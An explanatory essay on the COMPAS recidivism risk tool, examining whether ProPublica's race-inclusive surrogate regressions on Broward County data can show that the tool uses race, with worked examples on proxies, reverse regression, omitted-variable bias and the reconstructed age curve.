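# Whether a model that includes race can show that a risk tool uses race

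## The COMPAS dispute and what it means for a tool to use race

A risk tool is a formula or program that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest. Courts, jails and probation departments in the United States use these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, how closely to supervise someone, or where to house a prisoner. The best known of these tools is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a private company that now does business as equivant, developed it.

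COMPAS became famous in 2016 through ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of the tool's scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The reporters found that the tool erred in different directions for Black and white defendants, and that Black defendants got higher scores even after adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel the field of algorithmic fairness research.

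The reporters could not see the COMPAS formula, which the company keeps secret. For the adjusted comparison, they fitted their own statistical model to the scores, included race as a variable, and drew their conclusion from that model. Whether such a model can show that a tool uses race is a narrower question than whether COMPAS is fair. Answering it requires knowing what goes into the scores, what information the reporters had, and what "uses race" means.

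### How COMPAS arrives at a score

Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan told ProPublica that he wanted a tool covering the major theories about the causes of crime, so the questionnaire is long, with 137 items. Defendants answer some, and others come from criminal records. The items include the number of past arrests, whether a parent ever went to prison, how often the defendant feels bored, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. The software combines the answers into subscales, each a number for one theme, such as history of violence.

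Two scores matter for the dispute. The general score concerns any new misdemeanor or felony within two years, and the violent score concerns violent offences. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) Northpointe wrote out the violent score as a weighted sum, which in slightly tidier notation is:

$$\text{violent score} = -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{history of violence}) + w_4(\text{vocation/education}) + w_5(\text{history of noncompliance})$$

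Each *w* is a weight, or multiplier, whose size reflects how strongly that item was associated with later offences in Northpointe's study data. Noncompliance means failures under supervision, such as a revoked probation. The minus signs mean that older people, and people first arrested later in life, get lower scores. The software then ranks the result against a reference group of other offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 typically count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

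Age strongly affects the violent score. The guide gives the example of a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, who is in the top decile on the history of violence subscale but has a violent score of only 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his violent score would be 8.

The general score works in much the same way, with a partly different set of subscales, but Northpointe has described it less clearly. The summary of the general score in Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) includes criminal associates and early delinquency among the main factors, but the list of scale items under it has only criminal involvement, vocation and education, and drug problems. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct the formula from public records and took the inputs to be those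 three subscales plus the two ages. They also counted the questionnaire items behind each subscale and how many of them they could compute for Broward County.

| Subscale | Questionnaire items | Items computable from the Broward records | Score it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 | General |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0 | General |
| Vocation/education | 12 | 0 | Both |
| History of violence | 9 | 8 | Violent |
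| History of noncompliance | 5 | 3 | Violent |

By this count, each score draws on at most 26 items, and the two scores together on no more than 40. The common claim that all 137 answers feed the risk scores is therefore wrong. An article in *Science Advances* made this claim in January 2018, and equivant called it "highly misleading" in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. The company wrote that most of the 137 items measure needs (problems that staff might address through treatment or supervision) and are not used to predict risk, which relies on "six inputs only". An "input" here must mean a whole subscale or an age, since a single subscale can contain a dozen questions. Even on that reading, the figure does not match the five terms in Northpointe's formula for the violent score.

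Rudin and her co-authors had written that COMPAS is based on up to 137 variables. After Northpointe objected, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) wrote in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the violent score uses up to 26.

Race is not among the listed inputs, and ProPublica told its readers that the questionnaire does not ask about it, but the inputs may still be correlated with race. Two variables are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together across people, so that knowing one improves a guess at the other. A variable correlated with race is called a proxy because it can stand in for race in a formula that does not include race. Brennan told the reporters that it is difficult to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and unemployment, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate.

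The public has the list of inputs but not the weights. Northpointe's representatives answered that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues quote that answer and point out that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

COMPAS is still in use in 2026, though how widely is hard to establish. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft prepared for a county jail in New Mexico, Severson (2026) reports that staff there use it within 72 hours of a person's admission to set a custody level, which is a decision about housing inside the jail. The scale Severson tested predicts misconduct in custody. Severson puts the number of jurisdictions using COMPAS in the hundreds, but the sources for that figure date from 2009 and 2019. In 2016 ProPublica found COMPAS in use throughout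 Wisconsin's corrections system and in New York State's probation departments outside New York City, but that doesn't show whether those places still use it.

### The Broward County records

Broward County adopted COMPAS in 2008, hoping to relieve its crowded jails. By the time ProPublica investigated, the sheriff's office was scoring nearly everyone soon after booking, except people facing murder and other capital charges. It passed the scores to the judges who decide on release before trial. ProPublica's reporters chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

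ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters assembled the data. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded assessments from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and mistyped dates caused some wrong matches, and the reporters found an error rate of 3.75 percent in a random sample of 400 cases. They used jail and prison records to determine how long each person had been locked up and so unable to commit a new offence outside.

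The reporters used the sheriff's office's racial classifications, which were Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but not a traffic ticket or an arrest for missing a court hearing. They had enough follow-up data for 7,214 defendants. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study that uses the released file on these defendants, describes it as having one row per defendant and 53 columns, including COMPAS scores, age, sex and race. The statistical model of the general score used data on 6,172 people, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 were white.

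The records do not contain the questionnaire answers. An outsider can compute everything in the criminal involvement subscale and most of the items on violence, but none of the 22 items on work, schooling and drugs. To compute the noncompliance items, Rudin and colleagues had to add probation records from the county clerk. They expected the two missing subscales to be highly correlated with race, so an analyst who has data on race but not on employment and education would have difficulty telling which of them affected a score. No one outside the company and its clients can check a reconstruction against the real formula, and Rudin and colleagues concede that they cannot verify their own hypotheses about it.

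### From a fitted model to a claim about the tool

A surrogate model is one that an outsider fits to a tool's scores to learn how the tool behaves. The outsider takes a set of people whose scores are available, picks some facts about them, and looks for the formula that predicts the scores from those facts with the smallest errors. That formula may or may not resemble the tool's own.

Suppose a risk tool gives one point for each prior arrest and uses no other information. An outsider knows six people's scores and racial groups but not their arrest records. The three people in group A have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the three in group B have 3, 4 and 5. A good surrogate is "two points, plus two more for members of group B", which is never off by more than one point. The best surrogate without race predicts 3 for everybody and is off by two points for the lowest and highest scorers. Including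 race therefore improves the surrogate's predictions, even though the tool doesn't use race.

ProPublica's surrogate was a regression, a formula that gives each variable its own coefficient. It contained race together with age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the current charge and later arrests. From it the reporters concluded that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher general score. The disputed inference, written out in full, runs like this:

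1. A surrogate model that includes race predicts the tool's scores well, and it gives race a clear effect.
2. If a surrogate model predicts a tool's scores well, then the variables that matter in the surrogate are the ones that matter in the tool.
3. Therefore the tool uses race.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise can be checked by fitting a model, and Rudin and colleagues replicated the result, again finding a large and statistically significant race coefficient in their slightly modified version of the data. The second premise usually goes unstated, and the arrest-counting tool is a counterexample to it.

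Rudin, Wang and Coker replied to ProPublica that an accurate model that depends on race is "not sufficient to prove that COMPAS ...". Race in the Broward data is correlated with both age and criminal history, so a surrogate that models either one badly can attribute part of its effect to race. They also fitted models with and without race and found the two almost equally accurate. They concluded only that COMPAS need not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which leaves open whether it does.

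It is debatable whether ProPublica ever made the inference in this bare form. Rudin and colleagues say the reporters concluded that being African American "leads to" a higher score. In its methods article, ProPublica more cautiously called race "predictive of a higher score". But it also told a general audience, under a headline calling the software biased against Black people, that its test had "isolated the effect of race", which readers could reasonably take as a claim about how the tool works. The phrase "uses race" is loose enough to cover both readings and two others.

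### Four things "uses race" can mean

In the formulas below, *T* is the tool, *S* is its score, *R* is a person's race, and *a* and *b* are two racial groups. *E* is an average, and *P* is a share of people. Unless otherwise noted, groups A and B in the examples have the same criminal records, and people with the same record have the same chance of a new arrest. Prior arrests are the variable an analyst holds constant.

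**Direct use of race.** Race is one of the tool's inputs, and changing it changes the score for at least some people with other facts *x*:

$$T(x, a) \neq T(x, b)$$

Only a strange tool could use race directly and yet show no differences between groups. Suppose a tool counts prior arrests and then adjusts the score by date of birth. In group A it adds a point for people born on an odd day and subtracts a point for people born on an even day, and in group B it does the reverse. Switching a person's race therefore changes their score by two points. But day of birth is unrelated to race and the adjustments cancel within each group, so the groups have the same spread of scores and the same error rates. In any ordinary tool, direct use of race would show up as a difference between similar people of different races. The example mainly shows that equal averages do not prove that a tool ignores race.

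**Proxy use.** The score responds to some input *z*, other than race itself, that is strongly associated with race:

$$T(x, z) \neq T(x, z'), \quad \text{with } z \text{ strongly associated with } R$$

Suppose a tool counts prior arrests, adds a point for an address on the south side of town, and subtracts one for enrolment in a trade course. In group B, 80 percent of people live on the south side and 80 percent are enrolled, compared with 20 percent for each in group A. Within each group, address, enrolment and arrests are unrelated to one another. Address and enrolment are both proxies for group membership and both affect scores. But in each group 16 percent of people gain a point, 16 percent lose one and the rest see no net change, so the proxies create no gap between the groups, either overall or among people with the same number of arrests. Real proxies rarely offset each other this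 exactly, and when they push scores in the same direction, they produce gaps.

**A residual race effect.** Average scores differ by race among people who are alike on the admissible variables *W*, the ones an analyst accepts as legitimate grounds for a score and therefore holds constant:

$$E[S \mid R = a, W = w] \neq E[S \mid R = b, W = w]$$

This can happen even when the tool uses neither race nor a proxy for it. Suppose a tool counts only missed court dates. The two groups have the same distribution of missed dates, and the chance of a new arrest depends only on that count. Each missed date has led to one arrest, and police have also arrested everyone in group B one extra time for an unrelated reason. Among people with three prior arrests, those in group A have therefore missed three court dates and those in group B two, so group A scores one point higher. This difference appears only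 because the analyst holds prior arrests constant. Overall, the two groups have the same scores and error rates.

**Gaps in averages or error rates.** The groups differ in their average score, or in how often the tool is wrong about them:

$$E[S \mid R = a] \neq E[S \mid R = b] \quad \text{or} \quad P(\text{high} \mid \text{no new arrest}, a) \neq P(\text{high} \mid \text{no new arrest}, b)$$

A tool that omits race can give groups different average scores only if its inputs, singly or together, are associated with race, so the example here has to use error rates. Suppose a tool rates people high if they have ever missed a court date and low if they have not, and half of each group has missed one. An analyst who holds missed dates constant finds no difference in ratings between the groups. In group A, 70 percent of those rated high and 30 percent of those rated low are arrested again. In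 group B, 50 percent of those with either rating are arrested again. Among people with no new arrest, the tool therefore rated 30 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B high.

Most of the public argument about COMPAS concerned gaps of this last kind. Among Broward defendants without a new arrest in two years, 44.9 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 47.7 percent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was starker with the company's preferred cut point. Other researchers concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the reporters had used faulty statistics and had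 not shown racial bias in COMPAS.

Error rates don't settle whether COMPAS takes race as an input, relies on proxies or leaves a residual race effect, because they depend on each group's pattern of later arrests as well as on the tool's formula. Rudin and colleagues found that a model that uses only a defendant's age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

A surrogate regression that includes race compares people of different races who are alike on the model's other variables, so it estimates a residual race effect. That effect may be worth knowing, but its size depends on which variables the analyst holds constant, and researchers disagree about whether criminal history should be one of them. The best evidence on whether COMPAS uses race directly is its published list of inputs, which does not include race. Proxy use is the hardest of the four to judge from outside because the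 most likely proxies, the answers about work and schooling, are missing from the Broward records.

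## Fitting a model of the scores that includes race

ProPublica's adjusted comparison comes from two logistic regressions, one for each COMPAS score. The regression for the general score covers 6,172 of the 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up. The reporters excluded the rest, mostly because their arrest fell more than 30 days before or after the COMPAS screening, so the reporters could not be confident of having the right offence.

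The reporters reduced the ten-point score to two outcomes, either low or medium-to-high. Responsibly's *Demo*, a public rerun of the calculations, counts 3,421 people with low scores and 2,751 with higher ones. ProPublica justified the cut by citing Northpointe's guide, where the company notes that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The cut loses information because it separates a 4 from a 5 but treats every score from 5 to 10 as the same result.

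The predictors were the ones already listed, with age split into three bands and the current charge classed as a felony or a misdemeanor.

### Reading the coefficients

A logistic regression predicts the chance *p* of a yes-or-no outcome, here a medium or high score. It works with the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a chance of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. The model adds up a constant and a term for each characteristic, and the total is the natural logarithm of the odds:

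$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,(\text{Black}) + 1.308\,(\text{under 25}) + 0.269\,(\text{priors}) + \dots$$

"Black" and "under 25" equal 1 when the description applies and 0 when it doesn't. Each coefficient is a comparison with a reference category, which is white for race, 25 to 45 for age, male for sex and felony for the charge. Because the total is the logarithm of the odds, adding a coefficient multiplies the odds by *e* raised to that coefficient. The coefficient for "Black" is 0.477, which gives 1.61, so a Black defendant has 1.61 times the odds of a white defendant who is the same on every other variable in the model.

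The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another.

| Variable | General score (6,172 people) | Violent score (4,020 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.477 (0.069) | 0.659 (0.108) |
| Under 25 | 1.308 (0.076) | 3.146 (0.115) |
| Over 45 | −1.356 (0.099) | −1.742 (0.184) |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 (0.011) | 0.138 (0.012) |
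| Female | 0.221 (0.080) | −0.729 (0.127) |
| Misdemeanor charge | −0.311 (0.067) | −0.164 (0.098) |
| New arrest within two years (violent offences only, for the violent score) | 0.686 (0.064) | 0.934 (0.115) |
| Constant | −1.526 (0.079) | −2.243 (0.113) |

The race coefficient for the general score is almost seven standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it. It is much smaller than the coefficients for age and is equivalent to about 1.8 extra prior offences. In the model of the violent score, the race coefficient is equivalent to nearly five extra prior offences, partly because each prior offence has a smaller effect there.

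The other variables account for much of the raw gap. Before adjustment, 57.6 percent of Black defendants and 33.1 percent of white defendants had a medium or high general score. The difference in log-odds is about 1.01, roughly twice the adjusted coefficient.

### Rebuilding the 45 percent figure

Odds that are 1.61 times as high do not make an outcome 61 percent more likely. To get a statement about likelihood, ProPublica had to pick a starting chance. Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 2 Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a teaching replication, spells out the conversion:

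$$\text{ratio of chances} = \frac{OR}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times OR}$$

*OR* is the odds ratio, 1.61, and *p*₀ is the chance of a higher score for the reference defendant, for whom every term except the constant is zero. He is a white man between 25 and 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no new arrest in the next two years. His log odds of a higher score are −1.526, a chance of 17.9 percent. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the log odds are −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, a chance of 25.9 percent. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, or "45 percent more likely". The same steps give the violent model's figure of 77.3 percent, from chances of about 9.6 and 17.0 percent.

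Berkeley D-Lab's 95 percent confidence interval for the race coefficient runs from 0.341 to 0.613, which corresponds to an increase in likelihood of between 31 and 60 percent for this reference defendant.

It also applies only to people whose starting chance is close to 17.9 percent. The same coefficient gives other percentages for other men facing a felony charge with no later arrest:

| Defendant | Chance if white | Chance if Black | Black defendant more likely by |
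|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors | 5.3% | 8.3% | 56% |
| 25 to 45, no priors | 17.9% | 25.9% | 45% |
| Under 25, one prior | 51.3% | 62.9% | 23% |
| Under 25, five priors | 75.5% | 83.3% | 10% |

At a baseline of exactly one half, the answer is again about 23 percent. A smaller percentage does not necessarily mean a smaller gap, because the third row has the largest difference in percentage points.

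Northpointe complained that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted these ratios. ProPublica's arithmetic for the race figures is correct. The complaint about interpretation has more merit, because ProPublica wrote that Black defendants in general were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, which its model does not imply.

### What the race coefficient establishes

The coefficient shows that a race effect remains after controlling for these variables in this form. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports a similar model, fitted to defendants with no new arrest and using age in years instead of bands, in which race was also significant.

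A regression can separate the effect of race only from the effects of the variables it includes, and only as well as it models them. The ProPublica regression puts 26-year-olds and 44-year-olds in the same age group and leaves out the questionnaire answers, so ProPublica's claim to have "isolated the effect of race" goes further than the regression supports.

The coefficient for a new arrest is 0.686, which is larger than the coefficient for race and even more clearly different from zero. Yet COMPAS cannot have used the new arrest, because it had not happened when the software computed the score. The coefficient is probably large because people who were later arrested again already differed in ways that COMPAS recorded and the regression did not, such as their answers about employment or drug use. Race could have acquired its coefficient in the same way, so a large and significant coefficient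 in this regression is no evidence that the tool uses that variable.

Researchers still draw causal conclusions from models of this kind. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three causal-inference methods to the COMPAS data and reports bias of 12 to 19 percent against Black and Hispanic people, which it attributes to race. Such methods can adjust for other variables more flexibly than ProPublica's regression, but they cannot adjust for answers missing from the file. The result for Hispanic people also seems to conflict with ProPublica's general model, where the coefficient for Hispanic defendants was −0.428, meaning they were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

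### The objection that the regression runs backwards

Northpointe also called ProPublica's models misspecified "reverse" regressions. ProPublica predicted the score partly from later arrests, whereas a forward regression follows the order of events and predicts later arrests from the score. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made the same complaint in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, writing that the reporters seemed to have confused their independent and dependent variables (their predictors and outcome).

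ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether race was related to getting a high score, other things being equal, and had not been trying to predict who would reoffend. It said the gap was there both before and after it controlled for reoffending. This reply justifies the direction of the regression, because anyone who wants to know what predicts the scores has to make the score the outcome.

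The reply leaves out measurement error. ProPublica included later arrests to account for real differences in risk between the groups, but a single two-year arrest record is a noisy measure of risk, since many high-risk people are not arrested again and some low-risk people are. Holding arrests constant therefore removes only part of any difference in risk, and the coefficient on race can reflect the rest.

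The way the reporters selected people for the file adds a further distortion. They kept people who had either reoffended within two years or spent at least two years outside jail and prison. The records stop in April 2016, so someone screened in the second half of 2014 could enter the file only by reoffending. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* treats this as a data-processing mistake.

A small example shows how much difference the noise can make. Take again the tool that rates people high if they have ever missed a court date and low otherwise, with new numbers. In both groups, 60 percent of those with a high rating and 30 percent of those with a low rating have a new arrest, and nothing else affects the risk. Half of group A has missed a date, compared with a quarter of group B. With 400 people in each group, the counts are:

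| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, new arrest | 120 | 60 |
| High rating, no new arrest | 80 | 40 |
| Low rating, new arrest | 60 | 90 |
| Low rating, no new arrest | 140 | 210 |

In a forward regression, which predicts new arrests from rating and race, race has no effect, because people with the same rating have the same rate of new arrests in both groups. In a reverse regression, which predicts the rating from new arrests and race, race has a large effect. Among people with no new arrest, 36 percent of group A (80 of 220) and 16 percent of group B (40 of 250) had a high rating. Among those with a new arrest, 67 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B did. Yet the tool never receives race and gives equally risky people the same rating.

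Chouldechova proved a general version of this. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of its high-rated members who have one, and FPR and FNR the group's false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If a high rating means the same chance of arrest in both groups, the rating has equal positive predictive value (PPV). When the groups' overall arrest rates differ, a rating with equal PPV cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In Chouldechova's Broward sample, the overall arrest rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a rating with equal PPV was bound to produce a gap in at least one error rate.

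Economists had met the same puzzle in studies of pay. One can ask whether men earn more than equally qualified women, or whether men are less qualified than equally paid women. These questions can have opposite answers, even though they seem equivalent. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) cites a study of University of Illinois faculty in which men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests women were underpaid. But women also published about two fewer articles per five years than men on the same salary, which suggests they were overpaid.

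The Broward data have the same pattern. Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with the same later record. They were also more likely to be arrested again than white defendants in the same score category: 35 against 29 percent for low scores, 56 against 53 percent for medium, and 75 against 73 percent for high.

Goldberger worked out when each regression goes wrong. (Economists call the regression with pay as its outcome "direct", so the counterpart of ProPublica's model is the direct one, despite Northpointe's label.) In one of his models, employers pay for true qualifications and add a premium α for men, but the statistician sees qualifications only with random error. The direct regression then estimates the premium as

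$$a = \alpha + (1-\pi^*)\beta\mu$$

Here μ is men's average lead in true qualifications, β is what a unit of qualification adds to pay, and π* is the share of the variation in measured qualifications within each sex that reflects true qualifications. Unless π* is 1, the estimate is too high, and it can show a premium even when α is zero. In the same model, the regression that predicts qualifications from pay generally gives an estimate that is too low. Goldberger's other model treats measured qualifications as an incomplete but accurate guide to productivity, and in that model the direct regression is correct. The lecture notes *Discrimination* (Williams 2015) conclude that neither regression can be called more correct without knowing how the data arose.

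A new arrest is closer to the first model, since it depends on chance as well as on a person's risk. ProPublica's coefficient therefore probably overstates the gap in scores between equally risky Black and white defendants. The size of the overstatement is unknown, and the formula is only a rough guide for a logistic model with several predictors. The formula also assumes that the error in measuring risk is unrelated to race, which would be false if police arrested members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

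### What the forward regression answers

Flores and colleagues ran the forward regression on the 5,278 Black and white defendants. With only age and sex held constant, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest. (The similarity to ProPublica's 45 percent is a coincidence.) When the COMPAS score was added to the model, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The link between score and arrest also did not differ significantly by race. For violent offences, the ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.24, and the lower ratio was also not significant.

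ProPublica had also fitted a forward model but interpreted it differently. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring ones, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and Flores and colleagues objected to treating it as a finding in a sample of more than 10,000.

On the whole, the forward results support the view that a given general score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no racial bias, which follows if bias means unequal prediction, the standard they took from educational and psychological testing. But we cannot tell from equal prediction what went into the scores. Suppose each person's chance of a new arrest is 10 percentage points for each prior arrest, plus another 10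 for everyone in racial group A, and a tool computes exactly that. Its scores predict equally well for both groups, so it passes the forward test even though it adds 10 points for race.

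## How age, criminal history and unseen inputs can produce a race effect

A hypothetical tool rates people without a driving licence as high risk and everyone else as low risk, using no other information. Of 500 people in group A, 450 have no licence. Of 500 people in group B, 50 have none. An outsider who knows only each person's race and rating can build a surrogate that predicts "high" for everyone in group A and "low" for everyone in group B. The surrogate matches the tool for 900 of the 1,000 people, or 90 percent, although the tool never receives race.

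The surrogate is wrong about the 50 licence holders in group A and the 50 people in group B without a licence. Only the tool's predictions for these 100 people can show whether it uses race or licence, because both lead to the same prediction for everyone else. An outsider with licence data could fit a surrogate that matches the tool every time, and adding race to it would change nothing. Rudin argues more generally in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that if a tool does not use race explicitly, an automated explanation that it predicts someone's arrest because the person is black does not describe what the tool is doing.

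The Broward data include some of COMPAS's inputs, include others only with errors, and omit the rest. A race effect can then arise through confounding, where race is correlated with something else the tool uses.

### The size of the effect

Suppose a tool computes its score as

$$S = \alpha + \tau R + \beta U$$

Here *R* is 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, and *U* is the number of prior arrests. The tool adds β points for each arrest and τ points for being in group A, so τ is zero if it does not use race directly. An outsider without arrest records fits a surrogate with race alone. Its race coefficient is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Group A's average is α + τ + βŪ_A and group B's is α + βŪ_B, where Ū is a group's average number of arrests. Subtracting one from the other gives

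$$\text{race coefficient} = \tau + \beta(\bar{U}_A - \bar{U}_B)$$

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. If each arrest adds 0.2 points and people in group A have two more arrests on average, the race coefficient is 0.4 even when τ is zero.

Most surrogates include other variables. The same formula then applies, but the group difference in it is the difference that remains after adjusting for those variables, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. If group A is older, and age accounts for one of its two extra arrests, a surrogate that includes age has a bias of 0.2.

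An omitted variable creates a race effect only if the tool gives it weight and the groups still differ on it after adjustment. Omitting a variable can also hide a race effect. If a tool adds 0.4 points for one race, and an omitted input lowers that group's scores by an average of 0.4 points after adjustment, the model will show no race effect. A coefficient of zero therefore doesn't prove that a tool ignores race.

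The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression but only approximate for a logistic regression like ProPublica's, because leaving a variable out of a logistic regression can change the race coefficient even when that variable is unrelated to race.

### Recovering the age curve

An outsider who has the right input can still model its effect in the wrong form. Northpointe's printed formula for the violent score multiplies age by a single weight, so an extra year should lower the score by the same amount at 20 as at 60. ProPublica's regression groups age into three broad bands, so age makes no difference within a band. If either form is wrong, the surrogate is misspecified, and the race coefficient can absorb the part of the age effect that the form misses. This can happen in Broward because Black defendants there tend to be younger. Rudin and colleagues found a median age at assessment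 of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

Fitting a flexible curve to scores and ages can fail to find the true form of the age effect, because the curve would also include the effect of any unseen answers that vary with age. If young defendants tend to have less work history, for instance, and the tool adds points for that, the curve will exaggerate the effect of youth. Rudin and colleagues raise this objection to earlier attempts to reconstruct COMPAS from the public file.

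Their own method uses only the lowest scores at each age. They worked with raw scores, the numbers that COMPAS computes before converting them to the scale from 1 to 10, and they made four assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.
- No subscale can lower the score.
- At any given age, the term for age at first arrest is lowest when the current arrest is the first.
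- At most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale who is also facing a first arrest.

Under these assumptions, the person with the lowest score at a given age has points only from age. If the lowest score is −1.301 among 20-year-olds and −1.861 among 30-year-olds, then those ten years lower the score by 0.56 points. In the Broward data, the lowest scores fall along a curve that flattens with age, whereas a formula linear in age would produce a straight line.

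To describe the curve, Rudin and colleagues first fitted a smooth line to the lower edge of the scores. They discarded fewer than ten people who lay well below it, probably because their recorded ages were wrong. They then fitted a spline, a chain of straight segments, to 100 people who had no known criminal history and, in general, were facing a first arrest. For the general score the result was

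$$f(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} -0.056 \times \text{age} - 0.181 & \text{up to } 33.27 \\ -0.033 \times \text{age} - 0.961 & \text{from } 33.27 \text{ to } 49.82 \\ -0.021 \times \text{age} - 1.534 & \text{from } 49.82 \end{cases}$$

Each year of age lowers the general score more than twice as much for people in their twenties as for people in their fifties. The curve for the violent score bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, then by 0.070 until age 48, and by 0.026 after that.

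The assumption about people with the lowest possible values is the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see their answers about work, schooling and drugs. Some evidence supports it. At some ages, as many as six people share exactly the same lowest general score, which would be unlikely if they had points from different unseen answers. Rudin and colleagues also redrew the curve with at most 150 people of each age and got almost the same shape, so the shape isn't a side effect of the data having more young people, and therefore more chances of an extremely low score among them.

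The curve may be wrong for two reasons. First, the youngest defendants have had little time to earn a diploma or learn a trade, so perhaps none of them has the lowest possible score for vocation and education. If so, the curve is too high at the young end. Second, age and age at first arrest are the same for someone facing a first arrest, so the curve may combine the effects of both. The paper reports a search for a separate effect of age at first arrest, which found none. The curve is a plausible reconstruction, which the paper calls a conjecture.

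### What age bands leave for race to absorb

Suppose a tool uses only this age curve, and an outsider fits a surrogate with race and ProPublica's three age bands as inputs. Everyone in the example is between 25 and 45, so they are all in the same band.

| Age | Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | −1.637 | 50% | 0% |
| 34 | −2.083 | 50% | 50% |
| 44 | −2.413 | 0% | 50% |

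The average score is −1.860 in group A and −2.248 in group B. Since the surrogate treats all these people as the same age, its race coefficient is the difference, 0.388. If the surrogate includes exact age, the coefficient is zero, because 34-year-olds in both groups have the same score.

Grouping age into bands contributes far more to the race coefficient here than failing to allow for a curve. If the outsider enters age in years and assumes a straight line, the coefficient falls to about 0.01. Rudin and colleagues did not make this distinction in an early version of their paper, where they wrote that ProPublica had assumed linearity in age. The published version correctly describes three age bands.

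On the fitted curve, the general score drops by 0.87 points between ages 25 and 45, all within ProPublica's middle age band. The score at 27, the median age of Black defendants, is 0.34 points higher than at 33, the median age of white defendants. For the violent score, an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old differ by 0.92 points, though both are in the youngest band. These raw-score differences do not translate directly into ProPublica's coefficients, which describe the odds of a medium or high rating, but they are large enough to make the age bands a serious possible cause of the race effect.

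They are probably not the whole explanation. Chouldechova's regression, which used age in years, still had a significant race coefficient.

A regression can also misrepresent how criminal history affects the score. ProPublica's regression gives every prior offence the same effect. According to the item lists that Rudin and colleagues reproduce, COMPAS counts any number of arrests but at most five each of jail terms, prison terms and probation sentences.

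Suppose a tool adds 0.2 points for each prior, up to a maximum of five priors. In group A, half the people have no priors and half have 15. In group B, half have none and half have five. In both groups, half the people score 0 and half score 1. Yet a linear surrogate that includes race and the number of priors has a race coefficient of −0.4 for group A, as if the tool favoured its members. The surrogate adds the same amount for every prior, even beyond five, and the negative race coefficient offsets what this adds for group A's extra priors. Black defendants in Broward tended to have longer records, so an error of this kind could have made ProPublica's race coefficient too small.

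### Northpointe's answer on the formula

Jackson and Mendoza, who replied to the paper for Northpointe, said that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. They wrote that the guide was for practitioners and that any transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered in their rejoinder that the description is an equation. They asked whether the correct version replaces age with a proprietary function of age, and suggested that reporters could easily have taken the equation literally too.

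Northpointe's reply did not confirm the fitted curve. But according to the rejoinder, the company also described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. This description makes a nonlinear effect of age more likely, and it means outsiders cannot treat the printed equation as the actual calculation.

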